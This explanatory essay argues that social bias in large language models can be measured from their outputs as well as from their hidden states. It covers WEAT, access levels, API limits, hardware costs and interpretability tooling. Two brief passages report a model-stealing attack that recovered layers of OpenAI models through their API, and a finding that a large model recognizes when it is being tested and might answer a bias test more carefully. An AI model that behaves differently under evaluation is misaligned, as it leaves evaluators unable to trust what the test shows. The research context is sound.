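# Why the internal representations of large language models are hard to access, and the case for measuring bias from outputs

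## Internal representations, outputs and the two ways to measure bias

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and produces text one word at a time. Developers train these models on huge collections of human writing, from which the models learn stereotypes as well as grammar and facts. Recruiters, hospitals and schools now use them for work in which a person's sex, race or religion should make no difference. Researchers therefore try to measure social bias, which covers how strongly a model associates groups of people with stereotyped traits and whether it treats people differently because of their group.

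Researchers can look for such bias in a model's internal representations or in its outputs. While a model runs, it turns every word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and anyone with access to those vectors can check whether the one for "engineer" lies closer to men's names than to women's. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the best-known test of this kind. The second method is to send the model chosen questions and score the text it returns, without examining its vectors. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) both argue for this method. Both papers borrow from psychology, where researchers have long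 inferred people's associations from their behavior.

### From a sentence to the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he..." might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the four words here is one token. Every token in the model's vocabulary has its own row of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. The model looks up the four rows and adds information about each token's position, which produces four vectors called the input embeddings. At this stage, the vector for "professor" differs between texts only if the word's position differs.

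Next, the four vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a small network then transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin give a range of 12 to 96 layers or more, so a 96-layer model computes 384 hidden states for these four words. Attention makes hidden states depend on context, so "bank" has a different hidden state in a sentence about a walk along a pond than in one about a loan. Older methods gave each word a single static vector that was the same in every sentence.

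To predict the next word, the model multiplies the final hidden state of the last token, "that", by another table of weights. This yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin with four possible words, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Some services report the logarithm of a token's probability, called its log-probability, to users.

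Finally, the program either takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities by dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

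This last step can hide the model's probabilities. If "he" and "she" were the only possible continuations of the professor sentence, with logits of 2 and 1, the softmax would give "he" a probability of 0.73. A researcher with access to the probabilities could read this figure directly. One who sees only text could estimate it by sending the same prompt repeatedly, and a hundred samples at a temperature of 1 would usually give an estimate within nine percentage points. But if the service decodes greedily, all hundred answers would be "he", just as they would be if the probability were 0.51 or 0.99.

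Training adds another gap between a model's internal representations and its output. A model first learns to predict words from raw text (pretraining). Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which one has been marked as better, usually by people. These last two stages, together called alignment training, make the model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Bai and colleagues compare alignment training to the way societies teach people egalitarian principles, because it suppresses openly racist or sexist statements but may leave the underlying associations in place. Many deployed products also put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long. A test on such a product measures the model and its instructions together.

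### Three places to take a reading

Bias can be measured at three points as a model turns tokens into text, and *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the metrics in the literature by which point they use.

Embedding-based metrics compute distances or angles between the vectors for words that ought to be neutral, such as professions, and those for words that mark a group, such as pronouns.

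Probability-based metrics use the token probabilities that the softmax produces. The dataset CrowS-Pairs, for example, contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "My dad spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving" and the same sentence with "mom". The metric compares how probable the shared words are in each version. The score is the share of pairs in which they are more probable in the stereotyped version, and 0.5 is supposed to be ideal. Gallegos and colleagues relay the fair objection that an even split between stereotypes and their opposites isn't obviously fair. The score also ignores the size of each difference, so a model that slightly favors the stereotype in every pair scores worse than one that strongly favors it in two thirds of them.

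The third family of metrics uses generated text. The crudest metric swaps the group in a prompt and requires the answer to stay identical, which Gallegos and colleagues think may be too strict. Others count how often a word appears near terms for men and terms for women, compare the output with a list of hurtful words, or use a separate program to rate its toxicity. That program can itself be biased. For instance, toxicity detectors disproportionately flag African-American English, so a model that writes in that dialect may get a bad score for harmless text.

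Gallegos and colleagues consider generated-text metrics especially useful for models whose internals researchers cannot access. They also advise against relying on either vector-based or probability-based metrics alone, because both have shown weak links to how models behave in applications.

### What "bias" means, and two distinctions

Disciplines use the word "bias" differently. Caliskan and colleagues note that in machine learning it can mean any prior information, and that no intelligent system can act without some. Bai and colleagues follow social psychology and use it to mean stereotypical associations. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power. They separate representational harms, such as slurs and stereotypes, from allocational harms, where one group gets fewer resources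 or opportunities.

For measurement, it is enough to call a model biased if it ties a group to a stereotyped trait or treats otherwise equal cases differently. The classic demonstration of unequal treatment is a field experiment on human employers, which Caliskan and colleagues recount. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the applicants' names. Candidates with European American names were 50 percent more likely to be offered an interview. The study established this from the employers' responses alone, without access to their thoughts.

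Writers on language models divide bias further, using two distinctions that are often confused. *Intrinsic* bias lies in a model's associations apart from any task, while *extrinsic* bias lies in what the model does in a task. *Explicit* bias appears when someone asks the model directly, while *implicit* bias appears only in indirect measures. Abramski and colleagues explain that the first distinction concerns where a bias resides and the second concerns how openly it appears.

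Explicit and implicit biases can each be intrinsic or extrinsic. If a model agreed when asked whether women are bad at managing people, the bias would be explicit, and it would be intrinsic because the question sets no task. If the model tended to put "wedding" with "Julia" when matching a list of words with "Julia" or "Ben", the bias would be implicit and intrinsic. The same habit would be implicit and extrinsic if it led the model to assign Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. A model that turned down an applicant and gave her sex as the reason would show an explicit and extrinsic bias.

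Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Some call bias intrinsic when it belongs to the pretrained model and extrinsic when it arises in adapting that model to a task. Others reserve "intrinsic" for anything measured in vectors. Gallegos and colleagues do not sort metrics by this distinction because, they argue, most metrics can measure either kind of bias. Abramski and colleagues place intrinsic bias inside the model, yet describe their prompt-based method as a measure of it. They say that careful prompting builds a proxy for the internal representations. Whether it is a good proxy is an empirical question.

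### Levels of access

What a researcher can measure depends on the access the model's owner allows, and people who audit AI systems have names for the levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes these terms from software testing. With black-box access, a user can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities. White-box access is full access to the weights, hidden states and gradients (which measure how the output would shift if a weight changed), and it includes the ability to change the model. Anyone may download the parameters of an open-weight model, so anyone with the hardware to run it has white-box access.

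Metrics on generated text need only black-box access. Probability metrics need at least the log-probabilities. Embedding metrics need the vectors, which require white-box access or a grey-box service that, unusually, provides them. Altering a hidden state during computation and observing the effect on the output requires white-box access or a service that makes the change on request.

The meaning of grey-box access varies between papers. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) applies the term to a service that returns the probability of an output along with the output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) extends it to hidden activations and to training the model further on custom data. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, system prompts and tool records of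 a deployed product but no access to the model's internals, so the term doesn't settle whether someone can read hidden states. Black-box access has a more consistent meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it typical of most current third-party evaluations, although Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit.

### The Implicit Association Test and its vector counterpart

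The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998, is a well-known measure of implicit associations. Participants sort words or pictures into categories by pressing one of two keys as quickly as possible. *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) describes a version about age. In one block of trials, old faces and positive words share the "E" key, while young faces and negative words share the "I" key. In the other block, the faces switch keys, so young faces share a key with positive words. A computer times every correct response. The score is the standardized difference between the average times in the two blocks, and a person who is faster when young faces and positive words share a key gets a score that favours the young. The reasoning is that people respond faster when the pairings match their strong mental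 associations than when they conflict with them.

Visitors to the website Project Implicit have completed more than 40 million of these tests. About 67 percent of those who took the one on race showed some bias toward white people relative to Black people. Researchers still disagree about what the scores measure. The most common interpretation is that they reveal a hidden, unconscious attitude. Ratliff and Smith doubt this because people can partly predict their own scores, and because a person's score varies from one occasion to the next. They regard the responses as automatic, meaning largely unintended and hard to control. The psychologist Jan De Houwer treats the test result as itself an instance of biased behaviour, without assuming a hidden attitude. His interpretation suits language models because it requires no view about minds. Bai and colleagues similarly use "implicit" to mean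 measured indirectly, without claiming that a model is conscious or unconscious of anything.

Caliskan and colleagues replaced the reaction time with an angle. They used GloVe, a method that gives each word a static vector of 300 numbers on the basis of the words found near it, in this case across 840 billion tokens of web text. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles, and words that keep similar company tend to have a high cosine. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of target words, X and Y, by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, A and B. For a single word w, the association is

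s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B).

A positive value puts w nearer to A. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y).

Suppose X contains two career words and Y two family words, while A is a set of men's names and B a set of women's names. The career words score 0.10 and 0.06, for a mean of 0.08, and the family words score −0.04 and −0.08, for a mean of −0.06. The difference between the means is 0.14. The sample standard deviation of all four scores is 0.084, so the effect size is 0.14 / 0.084, or about 1.67. Psychologists usually consider an effect size above 0.8 large.

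The value of d measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, but not how far apart they are. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave d at 1.67, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference. With four words and a sample standard deviation, d cannot exceed 1.73, so the example is close to the maximum even though no word in it leans very far toward either set of names.

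A large d also does not imply statistical significance. To test for significance, Caliskan and colleagues consider every way of dividing the target words into two equal sets and calculate how often a random division would separate them as well as the real one does. Four words allow only six divisions, so even though the real one separates them best, chance alone would produce it one time in six. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, so a result can be statistically significant.

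When Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to real word lists, it reproduced every human result they tried. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment on people. Men's names were associated with career words and women's names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81, compared with 0.72 in the IAT. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the "subjects" of a WEAT are words and that its effect sizes do not have the same interpretation as those of an IAT, so the larger figure does not mean that the vectors were two and a half times as biased as the participants.

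The European American names from the résumé experiment were also closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two different word lists. The names with more pleasant associations were thus also the ones treated better, which is consistent with association contributing to treatment but does not establish it. Some associations are also accurate. In a companion test, the association of 50 occupation words with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. A WEAT score may therefore reflect prejudice or the state of the labour market, and often reflects both.

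The bias being measured may not be purely implicit either. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the test measures explicit and implicit bias together. This seems plausible because a large body of text contains both open declarations of prejudice and incidental habits of phrasing, and a word's single vector reflects both.

Current language models do not use static vectors like GloVe's, so later researchers had to adapt the method. One version, which Gallegos and colleagues describe, inserts each word into a bland sentence such as "This is ..." and applies the WEAT formula to the vector for the whole sentence. Another samples the same words in many different contexts and reports a distribution of effect sizes instead of a single one. Both versions still require access to the vectors.

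### The argument for outputs in four premises

The case that Bai and colleagues and Abramski and colleagues make for measuring bias from outputs comes down to four claims.

1. **Researchers often cannot read the internals of the models that matter.** Bai and colleagues point to companies that keep their models proprietary, and Abramski and colleagues add that the embeddings of models with billions of parameters are not easily accessible.
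2. **Embedding scores predict behaviour poorly.** Several studies have looked for a correlation between bias in vectors and bias in applications, and have found it weak, inconsistent or absent.
3. **Prompted tests can reveal implicit associations.** The IAT gets at associations through behaviour alone, and a suitably indirect prompt might do the same for a model that gives impeccable answers to direct questions.
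4. **Behaviour is what harms people.** An applicant loses a job because of a recommendation the model returned, whatever the angles between its vectors.

If every company published its weights, the first premise would no longer hold, but the second and fourth would still support measuring bias from outputs. The third premise addresses the worry that a model trained to be inoffensive will produce text that hides its biases. Without that premise, a researcher with no access to the internals would have no way to study implicit bias.

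Bai and colleagues accept that embeddings may better measure a model's inner representations, but claim that prompts can better measure its likely behaviour. They conclude that models which have gone through alignment training need new evaluations "based purely on observable behaviors in model outputs".

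## What stands between a researcher and a model's internals

The first premise, that researchers often cannot read the internals of the models that matter, combines two obstacles, permission and cost. A company may refuse to show outsiders the vectors its model computes. Even when anyone may download a model, it can be too big and expensive for most university labs to run. Abramski and colleagues treat these obstacles as one problem when they write that vector-based methods are increasingly hard to apply to larger models.

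Researchers can't read a closed model's hidden states, whatever the model's size, because its owner doesn't release them. An open model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB and runs on a single graphics card, and anyone who downloads it can print every hidden state it computes. The hidden states of a closed model of the same size would still be out of reach, even for a researcher with a grant to pay for graphics cards.

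### What the providers' interfaces return

Researchers usually reach closed models through an API (application programming interface), which accepts text from their programs and sends text back. According to *The Fabric*, from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give only black-box access. NDIF is a US research service that provides access to the internals of open-weight models, so it has a reason to stress the contrast. OpenAI's documentation is consistent with the claim as far as hidden states go. It lists the extra data that developers can request with an answer, such as the web sources a model searched, the output of code it ran, log-probabilities and an encrypted copy of its reasoning, but it does not list hidden states.

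Log-probabilities would be useful for measuring bias, but OpenAI does not provide them for some of its strongest models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers control how much they do this with a setting called reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two never return log-probabilities.

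OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives the same rule for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3. The entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, doesn't mention log-probabilities. The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that several GPT-5 models rejected requests for log-probabilities with the message that reasoning models do not support them, while GPT-5.1 still returned some.

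Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-6 Luna continues "The professor said that". With reasoning off, the service can report the probability of "he", and of "she" if it was among the most likely alternatives. But those probabilities describe the model with reasoning off, and an employer who uses the model to screen applicants may well leave reasoning on. The service also reports log-probabilities only for text the model writes. A metric like CrowS-Pairs needs the probability of every word shared by two sentences that the researcher supplies, so it can't be computed from these figures even when OpenAI provides them.

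Log-probabilities would be less informative for a reasoning model, even if researchers could see them. A model might reason its way to "he" in half of its runs and "she" in the other half, each time giving the chosen word a probability of 0.99. Any single run would then make the model look almost certain, even though it picks each pronoun about half the time. To measure that split, a researcher would have to repeat the question and count the answers, which requires only black-box access.

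Estimating a model's probabilities by counting its sampled answers has also become a little harder, because OpenAI doesn't let developers set the temperature when reasoning is on. The samples still show what users get, but the researcher can't tell how far OpenAI's chosen setting has sharpened or flattened the model's own probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the API doesn't show reasoning tokens, although customers pay for them, so the researcher can't read the intermediate steps either. Developers can carry an encrypted copy of the reasoning over to a later request, but they can't read it.

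Models can also change between two runs of the same test. OpenAI offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that always points to the latest model in ChatGPT. The company switched the underlying model on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A researcher who tested "chat-latest" for bias in September and again in December would have measured two different models.

Some providers also sell vectors, but these come from separate embedding models built for tasks such as search. A bias score computed from them measures the embedding model rather than the chatbot.

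### Why companies withhold the rest

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports the usual reasons for this secrecy. Models are expensive to train, so their owners don't want to help competitors, and knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack.

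Companies also worry about competitors copying their models. When OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, a software developer who builds on these models, takes this to mean that OpenAI didn't want others to train their models on reasoning it had invested in. He disliked the decision because it hides key details of how a model handled a complex prompt.

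The security worry has some basis. Carlini and colleagues recovered the width (the number of entries in a hidden state) and the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 through the ordinary API. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make this harder after the researchers told them. The recovered layer would be of little use for measuring bias because it matches the real one only up to an unknown linear transformation. That transformation can change the angles between vectors, and a WEAT score depends on those angles.

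These reasons justify some kinds of secrecy better than others. Publishing the weights would give competitors the whole model and let anyone train away its safeguards. Log-probabilities reveal much less, although Carlini and colleagues showed that they reveal some information. A single WEAT score computed on the company's own machines would reveal almost nothing about how to copy or attack the model. So a company with good reasons to guard its weights could still publish such scores or let vetted auditors compute them.

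### How far behind the open models are

None of this applies to open-weight models, so the first premise depends partly on whether those count as "models that matter". If open-weight models were years out of date, we would learn little about current systems by studying their hidden states.

Open-weight models are months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the two on an index that combines several benchmarks. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2,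 scored 368.

Counted this way, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on November 4. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so the lag at release shows no obvious trend.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, even by accident. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Still, on any of these estimates, researchers can read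 the hidden states of a model about as capable as the best public ones were less than a year ago.

However, we can't infer a model's bias from how far it lags in capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 can get the same score despite different training text and alignment training. If "engineer" lay close to men's names in Kimi's hidden states, that would be evidence that capable models can contain this association, but it wouldn't show whether Claude does, which is what a hospital using Claude would need to know.

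### How much memory a model needs

Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of memory. These models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), and the GPUs in research clusters commonly have 80 GB of memory each. Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 140 GB, or two such GPUs, and one with a trillion parameters needs 2 TB, or 25 GPUs.

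Storing each parameter in 4 bits (half a byte), a form of compression called quantization, cuts this to a quarter. The table gives the memory for the parameters alone, and running the model takes more for its computations.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes each | 80 GB GPUs | Memory at half a byte each | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4 GB | 1 |
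| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 203 GB | 3 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 70 | 1.4 TB | 18 |

The figure of 2.8 trillion parameters comes from Moonshot AI's download page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Anyone can download the model, but few university departments have 18 GPUs to spare, let alone 70.

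Quantization slightly changes the hidden states because every layer computes with rounded weights, so a bias score from a quantized model may not apply to the original. That is fine if people use the quantized version too, but otherwise the researcher should check on a sample of prompts that the rounding doesn't change the score.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. This saves a great deal of computation but little memory, since any sub-network might be needed for the next token.

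One internal measurement needs almost no computing. A researcher can read the embedding matrix straight from the downloaded file without running the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, the matrix takes up 1.6 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A WEAT on its rows would take seconds. But the test leaves out everything the layers do, and the matrix has no single row for a rare name that the model splits into several tokens.

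### How much data the hidden states produce

Hidden states also take up storage space. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which is typical for about 70 billion parameters, produces 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 hidden-state values per token, or 1.31 MB at 2 bytes each. Keeping every hidden state from a bias test with 33,600 prompts of 100 tokens each takes about 4.4 TB.

Few bias tests need all of that. The last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt, so many researchers save only that token's hidden states, which cuts the total to 44 GB. Saving that token's state from just one layer reduces it to 0.55 GB. A program could also compute the cosines while the model runs and save only the scores.

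Storage is therefore a smaller obstacle than memory. A researcher who doesn't yet know which layer matters may want to save data from all 80, but the total is only 44 GB, which fits on a USB stick.

### Taking measurements in a model split over many machines

When a model doesn't fit on one GPU, engineers have to split it across several, which they call sharding. In pipeline parallelism, one machine might hold layers 1 to 20 and pass its hidden states to the machine that holds layers 21 to 40. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of each layer's result, and the GPUs then add their parts together. Engineers often combine these and other methods.

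A researcher can read a hidden state on a single GPU by attaching a hook, a short piece of code that runs whenever a given layer finishes. The hook copies the vector, and the model keeps running. When the model is split across GPUs, the hook must be on the machine that holds the right layer, and it must run after the GPUs in the group have added up their parts, or it will copy only a partial result. Every GPU in the group then holds the same hidden state, so the researcher needs to copy it from only one. But steering, which means changing the hidden state to see the effect on the output, requires making the same change on every GPU in the group.

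Software that runs large models efficiently packs tokens from many requests into one pass through the model, so the vectors for a prompt about Julia may sit next to those for a prompt about Ben. The measuring code has to track which vectors belong to which prompt, or it will attribute Ben's to Julia.

Researchers once had to solve these problems themselves, but free tools now handle much of the work. One is *vLLM-Lens*, published on a UK government code repository, which lets researchers read and steer hidden states in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, it ran about eight times as fast as the standard method of attaching hooks by hand, and only about 20 percent slower than vLLM without any measurement. The developers ran the comparison on the cluster they had tuned their tool for, and they note that a planned version of a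 rival tool closes most of the gap.

They also timed it on very large models by running three lie-detection probes, which are small programs that look for signs of lying in the hidden states, on 371 text samples. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on four machines with four GPUs each. GLM 5, with 745 billion, took 5 minutes and 43 seconds on five such machines. Kimi K2.5 ran on 16 GPUs, fewer than the 25 in the calculation above, so its weights must have taken up less than 2 bytes per parameter.

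Those 16 GPUs used about 1.2 GPU-hours in total, which would cost less than $4 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the 33,600 prompts would take about 107 GPU-hours and cost about $320, plus the time to load the model and get everything working. This estimate is rough because the samples may have differed in length from the 100-token prompts.

A prompted test on a closed model can be much cheaper. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so sending the same prompts and receiving 20-token answers would cost about $13. If reasoning were on and the model wrote 1,000 reasoning tokens per prompt, those tokens would add $336 at the output price, and the prompted test would cost about as much as the white-box one.

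Measuring a model's internals can cost about the same as running a prompted test, but it takes more effort. A researcher can start a prompted test with a credit card and a short script, while measuring the internals of a trillion-parameter model requires 16 connected GPUs and someone who knows how to run them.

### Which models researchers have studied

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, investigated how far such obstacles had shaped research. They took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. They then looked up those models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing earns 25 percent. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored under 40 percent, although much better open-weight models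 were available by then.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer that a lack of good open models can't be the whole explanation, and that engineering and infrastructure may be part of it. They describe models of up to 70 billion parameters as manageable for labs with high-end GPUs, and larger models as much harder to work with. The survey can't show how much these obstacles mattered, because researchers also have scientific reasons to pick small models. For example, a computation is easier to trace through 12 layers than through 96.

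The survey also describes the field as it was in 2024, before tools like *vLLM-Lens*. According to a more recent conference abstract, *NDIF*, most studies still focus on small models because of computational limits, but the abstract gives no new percentage.

Researchers who study only small models might miss problems that appear in larger ones. *vLLM-Lens* cites work that found evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes it is being tested, in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. A model that recognizes a bias test might answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

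### Sharing one copy of a model

Most labs use a large model only occasionally, so it is wasteful for each to load its own copy. On an ordinary research cluster, each team reserves its own machines, loads the weights and handles the sharding itself. NDIF instead keeps a copy of the model loaded and lets many researchers use it at the same time.

The service relies on software called NNsight. A researcher writes an experiment as if the model were on their own computer. NNsight records the steps without running them and turns them into what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, a description of which values to read or change at which points in the computation. It sends the graph to NDIF, which inserts the steps into the running model and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep.

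In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three internal values of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 changes its next word after "The truth is the" to "lie". This takes three lines of code with NNsight.

For a bias test, the researcher could likewise select the last token's hidden state after layer 40 for each prompt, compute the cosines on NDIF's machines, and get back a few thousand numbers instead of terabytes of vectors. Petals, an alternative, spreads a model over volunteers' computers, but any custom step requires sending the hidden states back to the researcher, which is slow.

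NDIF runs on a supercomputing cluster at the University of Illinois and is free for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US-affiliated collaborator. Anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware.

NDIF doesn't offer every model. In April 2026, its *Get Started* listed various sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also listed gpt-oss-20B and said that users could have models deployed on demand. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best closed models when it came out in 2024, but newer models have long since overtaken it. Shared hardware solves the cost problem best for models at least a generation old. A team that wants to study the internals of Kimi K3.1 Pro probably still has to find its own GPUs, unless NDIF can deploy a model that large on request.

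### How much of the premise survives

Bai and colleagues' version of the premise, that companies keep their models proprietary, still holds. Outsiders cannot get the hidden states of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini at any price, and OpenAI also withholds the log-probabilities of its strongest reasoning models. A researcher who wants to test one of these products for bias has to work from its outputs or persuade the company to help.

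Abramski and colleagues' cost argument, which was about models with billions of parameters, is out of date. Two GPUs can run a model with 70 billion parameters, and a team with access to 16 GPUs can read the hidden states of a trillion-parameter model in a few minutes. Cost is still an obstacle for the very largest open-weight models and for researchers without a cluster or a US collaborator. That helps explain why relatively few people have looked inside such models, but it is no reason to think that looking inside would be uninformative.

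## What an embedding score means and whether it predicts behaviour

To run a WEAT on an open-weight model, a researcher must first choose which vector represents "nurse". GloVe has only one vector for the word, but a large language model has a different hidden state for it at every layer and in every context.

To get one of these hidden states, the researcher puts the word in a carrier sentence, such as "The nurse is here", and runs the model. The researcher then picks a layer and uses the vector for "nurse", the vector for the last token or the average over the sentence. With 32 layers and eight carrier sentences, up to 32 × 8 × 3 = 768 vectors could represent "nurse", and each might give a different bias score.

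### Positions, word pieces and layers

Attention in a generative model draws only on earlier tokens, so in "The nurse is here", the hidden state for the last token contains information about "is here", but the hidden state for "nurse" does not.

A researcher also has to choose how to represent a word that the model splits into pieces. If it splits "Lakisha" into "Lak" and "isha", the hidden state for "Lak" would be the same for any name that starts with that piece, so using only the first piece would not distinguish "Lakisha" from those names. The last piece or an average over both would be better. Models tend to split rare names more often than common ones, so this choice can affect one list of names more than the other.

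Researchers also don't agree on which layer to use. Early hidden states are still close to the input embeddings, while late ones feed the prediction of the next token, so they partly reflect which words tend to follow "nurse". *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) averages the final layer over every token in a sentence. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) also uses the final layer, but averages over only the word's own tokens, and then over up to 20 sentences. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that averages the first four layers.

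Delobelle and colleagues compared six ways of choosing which vector to measure in BERT, an older model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. BERT adds a marker at the start of every text, and many researchers use the marker's vector to represent the whole sentence. Bias scores from this vector correlated only weakly with scores from the word's own vector, even though the model and word lists were the same.

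### SEAT, CEAT and the carrier sentence

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May et al., 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), a version of WEAT that puts each word into a bland sentence. The templates, such as "This is the ...", are supposed to add no meaning, so that any association comes from the inserted word.

May and colleagues doubted that this had worked. They found many significant biases but also odd results that depended on the wording. They warned that their findings might not hold for other words and sentences, or in applications.

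To test the templates, Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of ten professions, scored the gender bias of each set with SEAT, and repeated this with different templates. Neutral templates would all produce nearly the same ranking of the 20 sets, but the correlations between scores from bland templates were often very weak and sometimes negative. Scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words. The scores became more consistent when the researchers used the vector for the inserted word instead of the one for the start marker.

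They also used BERT to predict the word in each template's empty slot and compared its predictions with those for "This is the ...". They measured the difference with relative entropy, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.70 for "That is the ...", 2.35 for "The ... is a person" and 4.70 for "The ... is an engineer", which they chose to be loaded. So the bland templates are less loaded than the engineer sentence, but they aren't neutral.

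The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), by Guo and Caliskan, samples real sentences instead of relying on a single template, which might be odd. It combines the effect sizes in a way that allows for variation between contexts. The researcher still has to choose a layer, a way of combining word pieces and a source of sentences. The source can matter because "nurse" may have different neighbours in news articles than in forum posts.

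### When all the vectors point the same way

All these tests rely on cosines, and cosines work badly when a model's vectors share a large common component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of (100 − 1) / 101 = 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. If the second number encoded the difference between pleasant and unpleasant, the original cosine would almost completely hide it.

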